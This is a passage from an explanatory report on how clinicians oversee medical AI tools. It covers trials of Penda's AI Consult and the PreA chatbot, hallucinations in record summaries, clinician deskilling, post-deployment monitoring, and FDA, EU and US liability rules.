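Clinicians still left many alerts unresolved. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda showed alerts to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the tool in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts without displaying them. Penda counted the visits "left in red", meaning at least one part of the visit was still red at its last check. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts did little better than those who didn't.

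Penda responded by having respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others. Managers also showed each clinician her own rate of unresolved alerts and how it compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the number needed to treat (NNT), which here is the number of visits with alerts needed to prevent one error. The underlying error rate follows from these:

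error rate without alerts = (1 / NNT) / relative reduction

For diagnosis, that is (1 / 18.1) / 0.160 ≈ 35%. The table shows the same calculation for each part of the visit, using results from March and April, after the campaign had begun.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Error rate without alerts | Error rate with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 28% | 19% |
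| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 57% | 49% |

In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, and the confidence interval included zero. The campaign probably explains much of the later improvement, although by then clinicians also had more practice and the software was faster.

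About half of the treatment plans still contained an error, and the colours were only a rough guide to which ones. Physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended in red, 54.0% of those that ended in yellow and 33.6% of those that ended in green, so a clinician who took the green tick as approval would have been wrong about one plan in three. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

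These error rates are uncertain because they depend on physicians' judgment. Two physicians grading the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22–0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The physicians graded clinicians' notes, so a clinician could score better by writing more without treating the patient any differently. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

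The campaign also carried a risk, because a clinician who correctly rejects a red alert raises her "left in red" rate and looks worse than a colleague who gives in to it. Penda had reviewed its red alerts and found them generally sound, so the pressure probably did more good than harm. The same target could do damage in a hospital with a less accurate model.

### Better notes, but no clear benefit for patients

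Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a sign she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. One case can't show how often AI Consult's alerts change patient outcomes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested that in a randomised trial between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the alerts and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure when a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis.

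Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the alerts and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. These raw figures don't account for the different mix of clinics in each group. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the first group and under 9% in the second. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the alerts were 0.77 times the odds without them (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

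The researchers estimate that the alerts prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. They found no serious harm from the tool, but detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

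The notes did improve when clinicians had the alerts. Independent physicians were more likely to rate the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate. But the researchers found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, which adds to the suspicion that some of the improvement was in the writing rather than the care. That comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real change in prescribing.

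The trial also shows how clinicians respond to warnings without added incentives to use the tool. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%.

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The advice was less than mostly safe in only 82 cases, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice. At Penda, failing to act fully on good advice was a more common problem than following wrong advice, which was researchers' main worry in the vignette trials.

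### When a chatbot takes the history

AI Consult checks a clinician's work after she has seen the patient, whereas a chatbot that interviews patients beforehand influences what she knows from the start. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such a chatbot, PreA, at two hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). PreA, which ran on a small OpenAI model, asked patients about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes, then wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

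The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Specialists said the reports made it much easier to coordinate care. Specialists in the trial also saw more patients per shift than matched colleagues outside it (28.5 against 24.8), though the researchers did not assign doctors to these groups at random.

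Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report, which is too short to check the reasoning. Unlike a doctor who approves a finished note, they then met the patient and could ask their own questions, but they had 76 seconds less to do so because consultations were shorter.

To check whether doctors had copied PreA's conclusions, Tao and colleagues tested whether a computer program could tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct, was 0.57, close to chance. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt what the model wrote.

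The test shows only that PreA did not noticeably change the notes as a whole. A doctor who copied a wrong diagnosis for one patient in 50 would hardly affect the overall pattern. The test would also fail to detect copying if PreA's reports already resembled what doctors usually write.

In a separate comparison, PreA's reports agreed with the doctors' notes on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and on tests in 70.7%. They disagreed in 2.8–5.7%, and in the rest the doctor had left that part of the note blank. When the doctor had filled it in, the two therefore agreed more than 90% of the time. This may be because PreA was usually right or because doctors accepted its suggestions. To tell which, researchers would need to know the correct diagnosis and look at the cases PreA got wrong.

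Google's g-AMIE reduces the physician's contact with the patient because she comes in only after the interview. In a busy clinic, a follow-up consultation would take her several minutes, while approving the draft would take seconds. A hospital that adopted this design would need to make sure physicians who often ask to speak to patients don't fall behind on their targets.

### A summary based on a fraction of the record

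A hospital patient's record can contain hundreds of notes. A summary is most useful when the clinician has no time to read them all, which is also when she is least able to check it. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint about Epic IP Insights, a tool built into the record software of a seven-hospital system. The tool produced 706 summaries and used, on average, 5.8% of the available notes.

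The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual statements, and an automatic detector flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinations. The headline 12% is a share of statements, not of summaries or patients. The average summary had about 60 statements, about seven of them flagged. At 20 seconds per statement, a clinician would need 20 minutes to check all 60.

The detector also makes mistakes. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 statements in a validation set, but those statements came from only five summaries, a small sample for estimating its accuracy. If it is equally accurate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate could be from about 9%, if all its mistakes are false alarms, to about 15%, if they are all missed hallucinations. Its count also doesn't show how many of the flagged statements could have harmed a patient.

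The share of unused notes is harder to interpret. Many notes in a long record repeat each other, so a good summary could leave most of them out. But if the tool never reads the only note that mentions a severe drug reaction, the clinician can't learn about the reaction from the summary.

When the researchers generated two summaries of the same record, only 37.9% of pairs had the same meaning. A day doctor and a night doctor could therefore read different accounts of the same patient. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. That caution seems justified, though the survey can't show whether it led clinicians to go back to the notes.

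### Whether clinicians keep the skill to check

Clinicians who rely on software for years may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. In Amoei and colleagues' table of four outcomes, this loss of skill would move cases from "only the model is wrong" to "both are wrong". The model's accuracy would not change, but the clinician would correct fewer of its errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Image software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, this software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that among doctors who had become used to such software, the detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

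That is a relative fall of about a fifth. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so a change in the patients, the workload or the choice of who was examined without AI could explain some of the difference. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, not as proof that the software caused the decline.

The evidence on language models is thinner. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe the long-term loss of skill from medical AI as poorly quantified. Penda's results offer some hope that clinicians can learn from a model, because those who saw its alerts started to avoid some mistakes before it warned them. The share of their visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among clinicians who did not see the alerts.

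However, the clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy the tool, and they always knew it was running. Penda could test whether they had become better clinicians by switching off the alerts for a random group after a year and comparing that group's errors with those of clinicians who had never had the alerts.

The tool's design may affect how well clinicians keep their diagnostic skills. At Penda, clinicians had to write down their own diagnosis and plan before the model commented, so they kept practising. A doctor who only approves the model's drafts gets less practice. A hospital could preserve some of that practice by having clinicians work a share of cases unaided, which would also give it an up-to-date measure of their skill.

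### Watching a model after launch

Hospitals can't rely on the results of a trial after the model, the patients or the staff have changed, so they have to keep measuring. Several of the easiest measurements are misleading. At Penda in 2024, clinicians rated 31% of AI Consult's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Reviewers later found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records they checked. Clinicians can't give a low rating for an error they haven't noticed. The same problem affected the count of hallucinations in the AMIE cardiology trial.

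A more reliable method is for physicians to review a random sample of outputs, but the result depends on what they count as harm. Early in 2024, Penda's own team checked 100 cases, one of which lacked enough information to judge, and found nothing unsafe. If 7.8% of the outputs had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been:

(1 − 0.078)^99 ≈ 0.0003

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the two reviews. The later reviewers counted minor safety concerns as well as major ones. They found major concerns in only 2.5% of records, and at that rate a sample of 99 records would contain none about 8% of the time. The two reviews also covered different months and possibly different types of response. A hospital that wants to compare its results over time should therefore keep the same definition of harm and have people outside the project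 do some of the grading.

Many hospitals also track the override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians in both reject 200. Clinicians in the first clinic reject all 100 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones, while those in the second reject 200 correct ones and accept all 100 wrong ones. Both clinics have an override rate of 20%, but only the first has effective oversight.

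Changes in how often clinicians reject the model's advice are also hard to interpret. The rate may fall because the model has improved or because clinicians have stopped reading its advice. It may also rise because staff are tired of being interrupted, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that people accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. A hospital can interpret the rate by having physicians grade a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations, as the panel in the Kenyan trial did with red alerts.

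Incident reports can reveal serious problems that a small sample would miss. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, and 16% of the reports involved actual harm. The reports don't include how often people used the devices safely, so this figure isn't the share of patients harmed. They also rarely show whether the AI, the hardware or the user was at fault.

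Penda has a better basis for its reports because it knows how many visits there were and logs the model's output. Any member of staff can report a safety concern, and the quality team can then check whether AI Consult gave bad advice, missed the problem or gave a warning that the clinician ignored. In 2025, Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had directly caused harm. But reporting still depends on someone connecting a patient's later illness with the original visit.

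Hospitals also need to retest a model whenever its supplier updates it. Penda can replace GPT-4o with another model without rebuilding AI Consult, but it tuned the alerts by giving GPT-4o examples of red, yellow and green cases. A new model given the same examples could produce far more red alerts, or too few. The surrounding software can also fail, as it did during the trial when a temporary configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

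Shadow mode lets a clinic test an update before it affects anyone. Penda could run the new version silently on current visits, compare its alerts with the old version's, and have physicians judge the cases where the two differ. It could add matched patients to test for bias, and old cases with known errors to see whether the new version still catches them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals also decide in advance which results would make them restrict a model or return to the earlier version, and who has the authority to do so. They acknowledge there is little evidence yet that such procedures reduce harm to patients.

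A silent test can't show how clinicians will react to the new alerts. Someone would still have to track their decisions after the switch, especially in the first weeks. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* suggests that this work often lags behind adoption, since the earliest adopters reported fewer practices for evaluating AI than hospitals that adopted soon after.

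## What do law and professional rules require of the overseeing clinician?

Many rules for medical AI rely on clinicians to catch a model's errors, as do hospitals that don't measure those errors. Some rules exempt software from regulation because a professional can check its advice, and others drop a safeguard once a professional has checked it. These rules protect patients only if the clinician's review finds the errors, and in several trials clinicians missed most of them.

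### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much medical software. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
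- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
- It is intended to let her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

A program that diagnoses a mole from a photograph fails the first criterion, so it is a device. The tool that listed possible diagnoses for the two-year-old with diarrhoea worked from typed symptoms and would probably meet the first three criteria. FDA regulation would then depend on the fourth, which concerns what the clinician can check.

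The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a minor correction to a revision issued on 6 January. Critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

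Under the new guidance, the FDA still regards a specific diagnosis or instruction as a device function, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may name one disease when the alternatives are highly improbable. But a model may also name one disease because it has wrongly ruled out the alternatives, and the clinician sees the same confident answer in both cases.

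### Could a language model pass the test?

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how their software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show the clinician what information is missing. This could help clinicians notice some hallucinations. If the answer about the two-year-old had listed hydration as unknown, the clinician would have had a reason to examine the child again.

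A language model would have difficulty meeting some of the other recommendations. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device, partly because doctors can't see which variables most influenced its recommendations. Nobody can reliably list those variables for a large language model either, and the reasons the model states are not a substitute for that list.

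A developer could reply that its product cites guidelines, which the clinician can read for herself. The guidance allows other ways of meeting the criterion and mentions AI only in passing, so it doesn't settle whether such citations are enough.

Even a product that met the criterion might not protect patients, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not how often or how well they review the evidence. The physicians who used CORA could open every source, yet they often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

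The FDA accounts for automation bias by excluding software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. But time can be short in routine care too, as it was for the specialists who skimmed PreA's reports.

### What the FDA may ask of generative devices

The FDA has not yet written rules specifically for generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. Patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of them, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

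The FDA discussion paper rates risk by what the software does and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices. A hospital therefore can't use it to work out whether its note-writing software needs FDA review.

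The FDA is considering tests modelled on the way doctors qualify. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes two stages. The developer first tests the finished product on benchmarks covering areas including false confidence, automation bias and performance in different patient groups. It then confirms the results by one of five methods, ranging from a replay of past cases to a prospective study with patients.

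Some of those methods can't show whether clinicians catch the product's errors. In shadow deployment, for example, clinicians never see the output, as in Penda's shadow mode.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because it would save developers money. Patients would benefit if independent clinicians reviewed random samples of the output, which is one of the FDA's suggestions.

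Few generative tools in use have been through any FDA review. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics cites a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a clinician-supervised language model function. Innolitics describes the product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, which may explain why the department doesn't count it.

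In 2026, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The status speeds up development and review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

### Messages that need no AI label after review

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

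The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft, and a doctor who has checked and corrected a message can fairly send it as her own. But the law sets no standard for the review. In the study by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians missed most of the serious errors in such drafts. A California clinic could send those messages without a notice that AI had written them, although a patient who knew might have questioned the advice.

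Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis both to review the records it creates and to tell the patient about the AI.

### A duty to look for discrimination

The main US rule on bias puts the duty on the organisation. Under a 2024 regulation that implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, health care organisations that receive federal money must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not the FDA regards it as a device.

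Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce their risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the part of the regulation that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The ruling weakened the regulation's protection for transgender patients, one of the groups for whom the Mount Sinai researchers found unequal recommendations.

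This division of work fits the evidence better than a rule that relies on individual review. A single doctor sees too few patients to detect a modest gap in referrals, but a hospital can test the model on matched cases before anyone uses it.

However, the regulation doesn't require that test, and what counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on the organisation's size and what the developer told it. The duty to identify tools is also easier to apply to a risk calculator with a box for race than to a language model, which has no fixed list of inputs and can infer a patient's background from other details.

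### Europe's requirement to design for oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly names.

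Awareness may not be enough, since even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice. A developer could meet the wording of Article 14 with an on-screen warning, but a test with planted errors would show whether the warning worked.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include time to check the output, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, not for diagnosis.

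A medical AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to certify it. That covers most software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment. One example is a2z-Drafter, which detects findings on CT scans and drafts reports. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that a2z-Drafter had been certified as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class, and stated that the interpreting physician "remains responsible for the diagnosis and clinical decisions". The company doesn't yet sell it in the United States.

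The Act lists emergency patient triage separately as a high-risk use. A general chatbot is usually not a medical device if its maker doesn't offer it for a medical purpose, even when a doctor asks it for a diagnosis.

Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would not apply directly. Until the duties start, developers still have to comply with the older device law.

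The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which accept more than one kind of input, such as text and images. It warns that health professionals may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or leave difficult choices to the model. It recommends that governments have a regulator assess and approve models for health care, and that independent auditors check those in wide use and publish results broken down by age, race and disability. Such audits could expose bias that a clinician can't see in a single case. But the guidance isn't binding, so each government decides whether to require the audits.

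### Is it fair to hold the clinician responsible?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians. Its 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, makes the physician ultimately responsible for her use of AI and accountable for any harm. She should be able to explain why she followed a model's advice, and she should document her reasons if she departs from it. The policy advises the state boards, which make their own decisions.

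The second expectation could discourage good oversight. A physician who has to write a justification when she overrules the model, but not when she agrees with it, has a small extra reason to agree. The effect could add up in a clinic with dozens of recommendations a day.

Madeleine Clare Elish describes a wider problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

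In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required of them. The policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe and by shifting responsibility from the people who chose it to those who operate it. Green would require an agency to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm. A hospital could apply this idea by planting errors in a model's output and measuring how many its clinicians find.

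*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a related argument that health care provider groups made to the FDA. The groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in this outcome, but their point about knowledge is sound, because a developer can measure a model's error rate across thousands of cases, while a doctor sees one answer at a time.

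There is still a good case for naming a responsible clinician. A patient who is harmed needs someone who can explain the decision and change the treatment. If the clinician, the hospital and the developer share responsibility without dividing it clearly, each can blame the others. A clinician who knows she will have to defend a decision also has a reason to think it through, and grounds to refuse when a manager tells her to approve drafts faster than she can read them. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* adds that a professional may be better able than a patient to recognise a questionable answer.

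This supports making the overseeing clinician answerable for her own decisions, but not for every error in the model's output. Fear of blame can't give her the knowledge to spot a plausible falsehood. For instance, the junior clinicians who worked with GPT-4o did not catch more of its errors when the stakes were higher.

A fairer division of liability would follow what each party controls. The clinician can question the patient, check important facts and decline to follow advice she can't assess. Her hospital controls how much time she has and which software she uses, and the developer controls how the model works and what users know about its errors. The medical boards' policy doesn't prevent courts from dividing liability this way, since a board decides only whether a physician keeps her licence.

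### A signed note with an invented allergy

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that her sister is allergic to penicillin. Note-writing software records the consultation and, in its draft, lists the patient herself as allergic. The doctor skims the draft and signs it. Eight months later, the woman is in hospital with a bacterial infection of the blood. The doctors there see the allergy in her record, so they give her a weaker drug instead of the penicillin-type drug that would have worked best, and the infection destroys a heart valve.

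To win a negligence claim in the US, the patient would have to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard and thereby caused the injury. The duty is clear, and the standard is usually what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. Expert witnesses would have to describe that standard for a technology only a few years old, and they might disagree about whether a competent doctor checks every line of a draft or only the most important ones.

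US judges sometimes assess a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent. Skipping it is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability that it prevents an injury, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a doctor's time costs $3 a minute and she needs 20 seconds to check the allergy line in a note, so B is $1. If the check prevents a $500,000 injury once in 100,000 notes, P × L is $5, which is more than B, so she should check the line. Checking the other 29 sentences of the note would cost another $29. If those checks prevented only $10 of expected harm, the formula would not require them.

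These figures are invented, and malpractice courts rely more often on professional standards than on this formula. Still, the formula shows why a doctor could be at fault for missing a false allergy even if nobody could expect her to verify the whole note. Her lawyer could cite the studies of detection to show that competent clinicians miss such errors, while the patient's lawyer could argue that those studies made a quick skim unreasonable.

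Causation may be harder to prove, because the patient would have to show that the better drug would probably have saved the valve. The doctor could also argue that the hospital team should have asked about the allergy before ruling out the best treatment. A court might then divide the blame between the doctor and the hospital team.

The clinician's employer would normally be liable for her negligence if she is an employee, but often not if she is an independent contractor. In many states, the patient could also sue the organisation for its own failings, such as buying the software without testing it, ignoring earlier reports of false allergies, or scheduling so many patients that nobody could check the drafts. The recording of the consultation would be important evidence. If the organisation had deleted it after a week, the patient might struggle to prove that she had spoken about her sister.

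A claim against the developer would face more obstacles. The patient might argue that the design was defective because the software failed to separate her history from her family's, or that the company knew about such errors and gave no adequate warning. US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead, but the ruling came early in the case, which did not involve medicine.

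The developer could also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a drug or device meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Courts would have to decide whether the doctrine covers note-writing software and whether a general notice to "review all output" is an adequate warning. The contract might require the clinic to pay for any claim, but this wouldn't normally stop the patient from suing the developer. The developer also couldn't easily rely on FDA approval as a defence. Innolitics thinks documentation tools may not be devices, in which case the FDA would never have reviewed this one.

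US courts do not appear to have decided a case like this. In their 2024 article *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found so few decisions on injuries from AI that they had to draw largely on cases about older software. Because state law governs most malpractice claims, courts in different states may also rule differently.

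The developer would be in a weaker position in the European Union. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would have to prove that a defect in the software caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court could presume the defect or the causal link if the technology made proof excessively difficult. The developer can't reduce what it owes her by showing that the doctor should have caught the error, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or the doctor's employer.
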